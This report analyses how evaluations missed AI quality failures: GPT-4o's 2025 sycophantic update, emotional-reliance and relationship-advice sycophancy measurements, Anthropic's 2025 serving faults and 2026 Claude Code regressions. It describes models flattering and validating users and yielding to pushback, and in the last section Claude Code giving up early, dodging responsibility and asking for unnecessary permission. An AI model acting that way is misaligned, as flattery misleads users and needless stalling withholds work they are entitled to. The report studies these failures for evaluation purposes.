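However, an available test would not necessarily have caught this fault. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures several kinds of sycophancy separately. Validation of the user jumped during supervised fine-tuning in every model family, while acceptance of the user's framing of a problem was already common in base models and stayed fairly stable in most. A developer who tested only for framing would have missed the rise in validation. The complaints of April 2025 were largely about praise and validation,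 so a test of whether the model agrees with users' political opinions, for example, might have detected little of the problem.

The other explanation is that OpenAI had a warning and overruled it. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to the post-mortem, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said that the team had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If that is right, people at OpenAI had identified the sycophancy before release.

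Both accounts agree that OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against favourable results from evaluations and an A/B test, and decided to launch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode. In OpenAI's defence, an expert's unease is hard to interpret without knowing how often similar unease has turned out to be unfounded. The company had released only five major updates of this kind since May 2024, too few to establish a track record. A rule that let any uneasy tester stop a launch would also block some good updates. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch while it investigated, which would have done far less harm than exposing hundreds of millions of people to a faulty model.

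The A/B result also deserved less weight than it got. User ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test. If people tend to reward flattery, that tendency raises both the training reward and the test result. The test was therefore not an independent check, and neither was the 767's glideslope warning at Faleolo.

The overruled warning explains the decision to launch better than the missing test does. OpenAI already had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it had used them mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. It might have used a sycophancy score the same way. Still, the missing test helps explain why OpenAI gave the warning so little weight, since the testers had no figure of their own to set against the favourable ones.

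### What users lost in August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. In the system card, a report released with the model, OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing sycophancy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* adds that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Outside experts also judged it safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

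Some users objected strongly to GPT-5. They found it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Some had relied on the warmth and validation that OpenAI regarded as a fault and had been trying to restrain. OpenAI could not have learned from an improved safety score what these users would lose.

The complaints may also have had other causes. One commenter in the forum thread *Adam Newgas's Shortform* attributes much of the anger to a botched launch that left users with lower limits and weaker models, but accepts that the reduction in sycophancy also provoked complaints. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the point is reasonable because users experienced all these changes at once.

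OpenAI moved partway back towards the old manner. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and customers gained a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH in April therefore remained.

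### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI had studied attachment to ChatGPT before the April update. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, frequent use is a doubtful sign of success, and HH had won its A/B test partly because users came back to it more often.

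A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a figure of 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. An A/B test on 10,000 users would include only about 15 such users, too few to noticeably affect an average satisfaction score.

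OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to handle such conversations better and measured the effect in three ways. A reply is undesired if it does not meet the company's guidelines, for instance because it encourages the user to prefer the chatbot to other people.

| Measurement of emotional reliance | Earlier model | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from actual use | GPT-5, August version | About 80% |
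| Clinicians' judgement of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |
| Automated test on over 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5, August version | About 95% |

The last figure follows from results in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. This test did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran it afterwards. The first score is low partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The clinicians' figure is less favourable, but it uses a different baseline, so it does not contradict the others. Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of the replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, so the standard itself is uncertain.

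OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests before each release. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.1 system card that its offline tests use difficult conversations close to a worst case, whereas measurements during use show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is shifting. By April 2026, some of the earlier tests had become too easy to distinguish between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a replacement in which a simulated user responds to the model's replies, so a problem can develop over a long exchange. The graders check every reply.

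OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same method and also forecasts faults by replaying past conversations with the new model. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

These tests cover only part of what went wrong in 2025. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's mental health and emotional reliance results and objected that the tests measure only whether a reply violates policy. A reply can comply with a policy on emotional dependence and still call a bad business plan brilliant.

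### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures flattery and undue agreement directly in ordinary use. It started from a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after keeping only unique users. An automatic classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another AI-based check judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

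Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, so someone who saw only the overall figure would badly underestimate the problem in those two areas. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, or about 4,500 conversations. About 1,100 of these were sycophantic, a third of all the sycophantic conversations the study found. Anthropic therefore concentrated on relationships, although spirituality had the higher rate. In relationship conversations, Claude would, for example, agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness because the user wanted to see it.

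Anthropic connects the high rate for relationships with pushback from users. Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but only 9% of those without. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that fine-tuned models give way when users object. But the difference in how often people push back explains very little of the gap:

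Relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

Other areas: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

If pushback frequency were the only difference, the rate for relationships would be about half a percentage point higher than elsewhere, far below 25%. Most of the excess must come from something else in these conversations. One-sided accounts are a likely cause, and Anthropic mentions them too.

The rates depend on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. As with the medical notes that Fox and colleagues audited, a stricter or more lenient grader might produce quite different figures. The 9% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations in which the model was too agreeable, while OpenAI counted users who seemed too attached.

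Anthropic used the results to write synthetic conversations about relationships for training its next models. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, making each model continue as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved in other areas. The test may exaggerate the gain, because Opus 4.6 started at a disadvantage if some of the sycophantic replies were its own. Much else also changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

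## Three serving faults in Claude that evaluations missed (August-September 2025)

In August 2025 some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline entirely to three separate faults in the equipment and software that run the models. The faults were introduced within three weeks, and the company's evaluations caught none of them. By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by throttling the models or quietly swapping them. The company denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

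### One model on several kinds of hardware

A trained language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for calculating with them. Serving a model means loading it onto computers that answer users' requests. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and API (which lets other programs send requests) or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

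Each kind of chip needs its own optimised software, so calculations using the same weights can differ slightly between chips. Anthropic aims to deliver equal quality on all of them, which means testing every change to the serving software on every platform. A customer pays for a named model and relies on getting that quality from whichever server handles the request.

Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic had emphasised that it never changes a released model's weights without changing the version number. But the version number identifies only the weights, not the software that runs them, so Anthropic could keep that promise while customers got worse answers.

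| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted token choice | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus models), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Wrong top-k results | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

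The postmortem gives two start dates for the top-k fault, 25 August and 26 August. The later date matches Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent those servers 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that needed only the ordinary window. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests over servers, which unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

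Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumes that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If this outsider's guess is right, the affected users were getting a different model under the same name.

How much the faults affected customers depended on which service they used to reach Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either service, so a company using Claude through Vertex AI could truthfully have reported no problems.

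Within Anthropic's own service, the harm fell unevenly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Suppose, for example, that users hold 1,000 conversations of ten requests each, and 0.8% of the 10,000 requests go to the wrong servers. If each request is routed separately, the 80 misrouted requests fall in about 77 conversations, and almost all of those users get one poor answer and nine good ones. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight users get ten poor answers each and the other 992 get none. The average quality is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing the eight users are certain that the model has deteriorated, while everyone they ask says it works fine.

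About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. This is compatible with a misrouting rate of 0.8% because people start many conversations in a month. If routing were perfectly sticky, someone who started 44 conversations at that rate would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. At the peak rate of 16%, two conversations would give about the same chance. The 30% includes both people who got a single poor answer and people who lost a day's work, and Anthropic gives no breakdown.

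### Corrupted token choice

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers, which caused an optimisation meant to save time to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

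Anthropic published its first notice on 29 August. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, dates the trouble with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. Users might have seen malformed replies or had problems when Claude Code tried to use other software. The notice attributes the trouble to a rollout of the company's "inference stack", the software that runs the models. This was almost certainly the token corruption fault, because the dates and models match. Anthropic was still removing the faulty software from Opus 4 when the notice appeared, although the postmortem says that model's trouble ended on 28 August.

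The company marked the incident as resolved early on 30 August, but the notice covered only the two Opus models. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted tokens until 2 September, and the misrouting peaked on 31 August. A Sonnet 4 user who checked the status page that weekend would have seen a resolved problem with other models and no mention of either fault.

### A compiler bug behind a workaround

The third fault arose in the step that decides which tokens can be chosen next. To avoid nonsense, the software excludes very unlikely tokens using a method called top-p sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. Ranking is slow because the model is divided among tens of chips or more, each of which holds part of the list.

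Top-k selection saves time by finding only the *k* most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is even faster because it allows mistakes among the least probable tokens. These mistakes should hardly matter, since the software would rarely pick those tokens.

Losing the most probable token can greatly change the output. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 6% and all other tokens together 4%. If Canberra drops off the list, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%. Sydney's rises from 6% to 60%, so the user will probably get a wrong answer even though the model calculated the right one.

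In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had already found that the top token occasionally disappeared on TPUs when the temperature was zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. They added a workaround but didn't trace the cause, a mismatch in number precision, until August 2025. Claude calculates token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, may convert some steps to 32 bits to make them faster.

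A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the most probable token can then be dropped. Its probability is 0.4012, which becomes 0.4004 in bf16, the nearest value the format can hold. One step finds the maximum in 32 bits, which is 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens whose probability reaches that maximum, but it uses the bf16 values. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4012, it drops the most probable token.

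On 26 August Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the precision problem, and removed the December workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been accidentally hiding a separate compiler bug that sometimes made the approximate top-k operation return completely wrong results. Removing the workaround exposed users to that bug.

The bug was hard to reproduce. It appeared only with some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), so other users' traffic could presumably affect whether an answer was correct. It also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

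Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and removed the new code from that model on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and removed the code there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there too as a precaution. It also replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation and moved some further steps to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency. During the investigation, its engineers learned that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, which largely removed the original reason for the approximation. The correction slightly changes which tokens fall near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

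### How an average hides a fault

Anthropic has not published how much worse the affected answers were. Assume, purely for illustration, that a test gives Sonnet 4 a pass rate of 80% when it works properly and 60% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the average falls by:

0.008 × 20 points = 0.16 points

A new average of 79.84% looks the same as the old one. To distinguish them, a tester would run a large number of items before the change and the same number after it. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of items needed in each of the two runs, or "arms", is then roughly:

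*n* = 2 × 7.85 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the normal pass rate, *d* is the fall in the average, and 7.85 is a constant that follows from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. For 0.8% of traffic this gives:

2 × 7.85 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0016² ≈ 981,000

| Share of traffic misrouted | Fall in the average | Test items needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (Bedrock's peak) | 0.036 points | About 19 million |
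| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 0.16 points | About 1 million |
| 16% (worst hour) | 3.2 points | About 2,450 |
| 100% (wrong servers only) | 20 points | About 63 |

The formula treats both arms as equally variable. A more exact version gives about 2,600 items in the third row and about 80 in the last, which makes no practical difference. The required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests affected, so a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many items to detect. For most of August, the fault affected far too few requests for a test of the average to detect it at any practical size. By the end of the month, a fairly large test could have detected it if the peak had lasted long enough to run one.

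All these figures assume that test items take the same route as users' requests. If engineers run an evaluation on a separate copy of the model, or send the items directly to a correctly configured server, the routing software can't misdirect them. The average then stays at 80%, and adding more items won't reveal the fault. Sticky routing also limits tests on the production path, because items that a tester sends in one session will mostly reach the same server and so count as little more than one independent observation of the routing.

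The last row of the table suggests that testers could use far fewer items if they recorded the server type for each one and compared the groups. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 10,000 items sent through the real system would include the 80 or so needed from the wrong servers, a hundredth of the number needed to see the same fault in the overall average. Testing the long-context servers on their own might not have been enough, because the harm came from short requests that nobody had intended to send there, and a tester would naturally send the long requests those servers were built for.

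OpenAI used this kind of breakdown shortly afterwards, when users complained about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that began although the product's headline figures showed nothing wrong. Engineers ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. A statistical analysis of user retention gave the finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. The team also found a token-selection bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and the team linked it to answers that users had reported. The investigation found no single large cause for the complaints.

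### Why the faults lasted for weeks

Anthropic received complaints from early August, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who mentioned capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Complaints about these problems may have made complaints about quality harder to pick out.

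Before a release, the company normally checked benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, had engineers do spot checks, and then tried the release on a small "canary" group. Like OpenAI's A/B tests, a canary trial can easily miss a rare fault. The load-balancing change of 29 August also looked too ordinary to suspect.

Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Some of the noise comes from chance, which the formula above covers, and some comes from the test equipment. In a later experiment, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, with six different allowances of computing resources and no other changes. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 0.5% under no limits. This 5.3-point difference is larger than the 3.2-point fall in the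 example for the worst hour of misrouting. Adding more test items does not remove noise from the equipment, because it affects every run on the same equipment.

Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a syntax error can run the code, read the error message and fix the mistake. An evaluation that checks only whether the final program works will count this as a success, even though the user has waited longer and may have lost confidence in the result. A stray Thai word in a correct solution to a maths problem doesn't change the final answer either. The evaluations measured whether Claude could complete a task, but users also relied on it to avoid obvious blunders while doing so.

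The faults also obscured one another. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. It had also just published an explanation for the Opus models, which may have made the new complaints look like the end of a known problem.

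### Privacy as a limit on diagnosis

To reproduce a fault, an engineer usually needs the request that triggered it. Anthropic's internal rules limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and the company gives this as one reason the investigation was slow. The rules protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude.

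The privacy limit mattered less for some of the faults than for others. Engineers could have found the routing error without reading any requests, by counting how many short ones reached servers meant for long ones. A program can look for Thai characters in answers to English questions without showing the text to anyone, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Privacy was a more serious obstacle with the top-k bug, because a plausible but wrong token is hard to recognise without knowing what the user asked. Even with the prompt, an engineer might not be able to reproduce the error on the next attempt.

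Voluntary reports offer a way round the restriction. Claude Code users can send a conversation with the /bug command, and app users can press a thumbs-down button. According to the status log, detailed community reports helped Anthropic identify and isolate the faults. But a report is far more useful if engineers can tell which machine produced the answer. OpenAI's Codex team redesigned its feedback command to trace a reported conversation through the system to the exact hardware, and Tibo writes that the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

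### The remedies and later evidence

Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of the serving software. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

The first promise can make a large difference even without more test items. If the tester chooses tasks that a healthy model passes 99% of the time and that a broken one still fails 20 percentage points more often, the results vary much less by chance. The formula then gives about 61,000 items for the 0.8% fault instead of a million. The second promise addresses the routing fault directly, because tests on the production path can be misrouted just as users' requests can. But it probably would not have revealed the fault before 29 August unless the results were also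 broken down by server.

InfoQ reports that Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objected to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code against known answers. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's published example of the compiler bug prints its results without checking them, and that the company responded by relying even more on evaluations. He has a good point, since the most probable token is either on the list or not, and checking this directly needs no statistics. But this bug changed with the surrounding operations and the batch size, so a test of top-k selection in isolation could easily have passed. The test would have had to run inside the complete serving software, with realistic batches.

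Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, an Anthropic competitor, wondered whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms justified the effects on development speed and customer experience. A single platform would have reduced the equivalence testing Anthropic had to do, but it would not have prevented the routing error, which sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration regardless of chip type.

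Sample size also limits outside monitoring. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes *MarginLab*'s tracker, which runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. The tracker counts a change in the pass rate as statistically significant only if it reaches about 13.8 points over a day (50 results), 4.8 points over a week (350 results) or 2.3 points over a month (1,400 results). The 3.2-point fall in the example would therefore be too small to detect in the daily or weekly figures. It could be detected in the monthly figure only if it lasted for most of the month, whereas the real misrouting stayed at its peak for an hour.

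There is little later evidence on Anthropic's remedies. According to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), a small fraction of the model's answers deteriorated from 3 p.m. Pacific time on 3 November 2025, and Anthropic released a fix at 10:45 the next morning. That took less than 20 hours, whereas the routing error had lasted a month before its fix. The faster fix is encouraging, but the notice gives neither the cause of the fault nor how Anthropic found it, and this fault may simply have been easier to see.

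*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's account of its next major quality problem, claims that in spring 2026 the company could immediately rule out a serving fault, although its evaluations did not at first reproduce the three product faults behind users' complaints.

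## Three product changes that made Claude Code worse (March-April 2026)

Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, although Claude's servers were working correctly. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes it had made to the program. The changes also affected the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building similar programs, and Cowork, an Anthropic product that runs on the SDK. The API was unaffected, so by Anthropic's account, a company that sent its own requests to the same models should not have seen this decline.

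### The model and the product around it

A programming assistant needs software around the model, often called a harness, which decides what text to send to the model, carries out its tool calls (such as requests to read a file or run a command) and returns the results. The harness also sets the effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. It stores the conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model has a record of what it did but not why. The harness also supplies the system prompt, or system message, like the one OpenAI changed to curb GPT-4o's flattery.

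Tests of a model usually hold all this constant. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a dashboard that runs every model with the same setup on a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores can't reflect a change like Anthropic lowering the default effort in Claude Code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which measures how code deteriorates as an assistant keeps extending it, lists the model, harness, effort level and software version for each result. A customer could run that same configuration, at least until the next update.

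The harness can also determine which model handles a task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites Reddit reports that Claude Code sends more subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, than users expect, and that only the verbose logs show this.

| Change | In force | Result of tests before release | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
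| Old reasoning deleted after a pause | 26 March to 10 April | Passed | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No regression | Worse coding |

The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the length limits also affected the new Opus 4.7. For 12 days, the lower effort and the deleted reasoning could both have affected the same user.

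### The lower default effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code used high effort by default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in a dialog in the program.

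This was a deliberate trade-off. The tests had indicated that quality would fall somewhat, and it did, but they could not show whether users would accept the loss in return for the time saved. On 6 April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, still called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic restored high effort the next day and later described the move to medium effort as "the wrong tradeoff".

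The tests may have understated the loss for people with the hardest work. As with the misrouted requests of 2025, the average loss can be small even when a few users lose a lot. Anthropic also expected people who wanted more thinking to change the setting themselves. It added a notice at startup and a visible selector, but most users stayed on medium.

Staying on the default is weak evidence of satisfaction, because a user who doesn't know about the setting looks the same in the usage figures as one who is happy with the default. One commenter in Cherny's thread learned of the change only after output quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work. Fortune (2026) described the change as quiet, although an Anthropic spokesperson had pointed out that the changelog listed it.

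### The reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text every time, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache. The copy expires after an hour without activity, and the servers must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. In an extreme example from Cherny, reported by InfoQ, a single message after a break in a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

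The change of 26 March was meant to make such returns cheaper. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code would delete all but the latest block of old reasoning, once, and then keep new reasoning as usual. A bug made it repeat the deletion with every later request. If each turn produces one block of reasoning, the model has this much to work with:

| Request after the break | Blocks kept as designed | Blocks kept with the bug |
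|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 1 |
| 30th | 30 | 1 |

Claude kept working but increasingly lost the reasoning behind its decisions. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a tool call, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The repeated deletions also caused repeated cache misses, so a change intended to save users tokens used more of them. Anthropic believes this is why other users found their allowances running out too fast.

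The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. An automated test normally starts a new session and finishes within minutes, so it never reaches the faulty state unless someone simulates the break. Even a test that simulated the break would have passed if it checked only the first request afterwards, where the table shows no difference.

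Anthropic calls these stale sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the post-mortem, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in recently started sessions. How rare a state is depends on users' working habits, which engineers can't learn from the code.

Anthropic's staff presumably leave sessions idle too, but many of them used a version meant for testing new features instead of the public build. An internal-only experiment with how servers queue messages made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how reasoning is displayed also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The post-mortem doesn't give the number of affected sessions.

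Counting cache misses might have exposed the bug sooner, without anyone having to judge the quality of Claude's work. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to AI providers, also had a caching fault. Answers stayed correct, and the only symptoms were more cache misses and higher bills. For the customers who reported it, the share of requests that found a cached copy fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. In Claude Code, a run of misses after each resumed session would have been just as easy to count.

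### The length limits and the 3% drop

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but also uses more tokens. To shorten its output, the company added two limits to the system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final reply unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the limits internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. It released them with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, while it was still investigating the earlier complaints.

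As part of that investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. It did not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or explain whether it meant percentage points. Among many evaluations, one may well show a drop by chance, though this is less likely when the same drop appears in two models. InfoQ described the result as a 3% drop in quality, which is a broader claim than one evaluation supports.

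Anthropic doesn't explain how the length limits made Claude Code worse. The model probably does some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls, so having to be brief may make it skip a check that would have revealed a mistake. Anthropic already believed that longer output helped on hard problems, so those problems were the obvious place to test the limits.

According to InfoQ, a Reddit user confirmed that the instructions stayed in the prompt after 20 April. But the user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which does not match the limits Anthropic withdrew, so it may come from a different instruction.

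Ablation is simple but expensive. With a normal pass rate of 80%, the sample-size formula used above for the 2025 faults gives about 2,800 test runs per version of the prompt to detect a fall of 3 points. A prompt of 40 lines, to take an invented length, needs 41 versions (the full prompt and one without each line):

41 × 2,800 ≈ 115,000 runs

If each line has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two of 40 lines would seem to matter even if none did.

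Removing one line at a time can also miss the combined effects of several lines. If a prompt contains both a word limit and an instruction to be brief, either may be enough to shorten the replies, so removing just one may change little. Testing every pair of 40 lines would take 780 more versions. Combinations may well have mattered here, because Anthropic blames the length limits "in combination with other prompt changes".

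### The promised controls

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It said it would test any change that might reduce intelligence for longer, run more evaluations on it, and release it gradually.

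These controls suit the prompt fault best. Wider use of the public build would have removed only one of the obstacles to finding the caching bug, because the display change hid the bug in that build too. A change gets the longer trial only if someone recognises that it could reduce intelligence. The caching change probably should have qualified for that trial, because it deleted reasoning by design, but Anthropic had built it as an efficiency measure.

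The company also ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The test covered only one known bug, and there is no figure for false alarms on harmless changes. Automated review has become more important since then. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (October 2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the program's code and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

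Some evidence suggests that Anthropic can release many changes safely, though it comes from a different product and a different kind of change. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August to speed up the company's chat site and desktop app. Engineers put risky changes behind switches, gave the riskiest to employees first and reported no incidents that affected customers. Speed is easier to protect than quality, because the engineers could automatically reject a change that raised the number of processor instructions, which varies far less than timings.

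### What users measured

The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, and covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions. A script caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that such cases rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. According to Claw Times, which relays figures from The Register, Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before making an edit to an average of 2. Claude also began to rewrite entire files when a small edit would have been enough.

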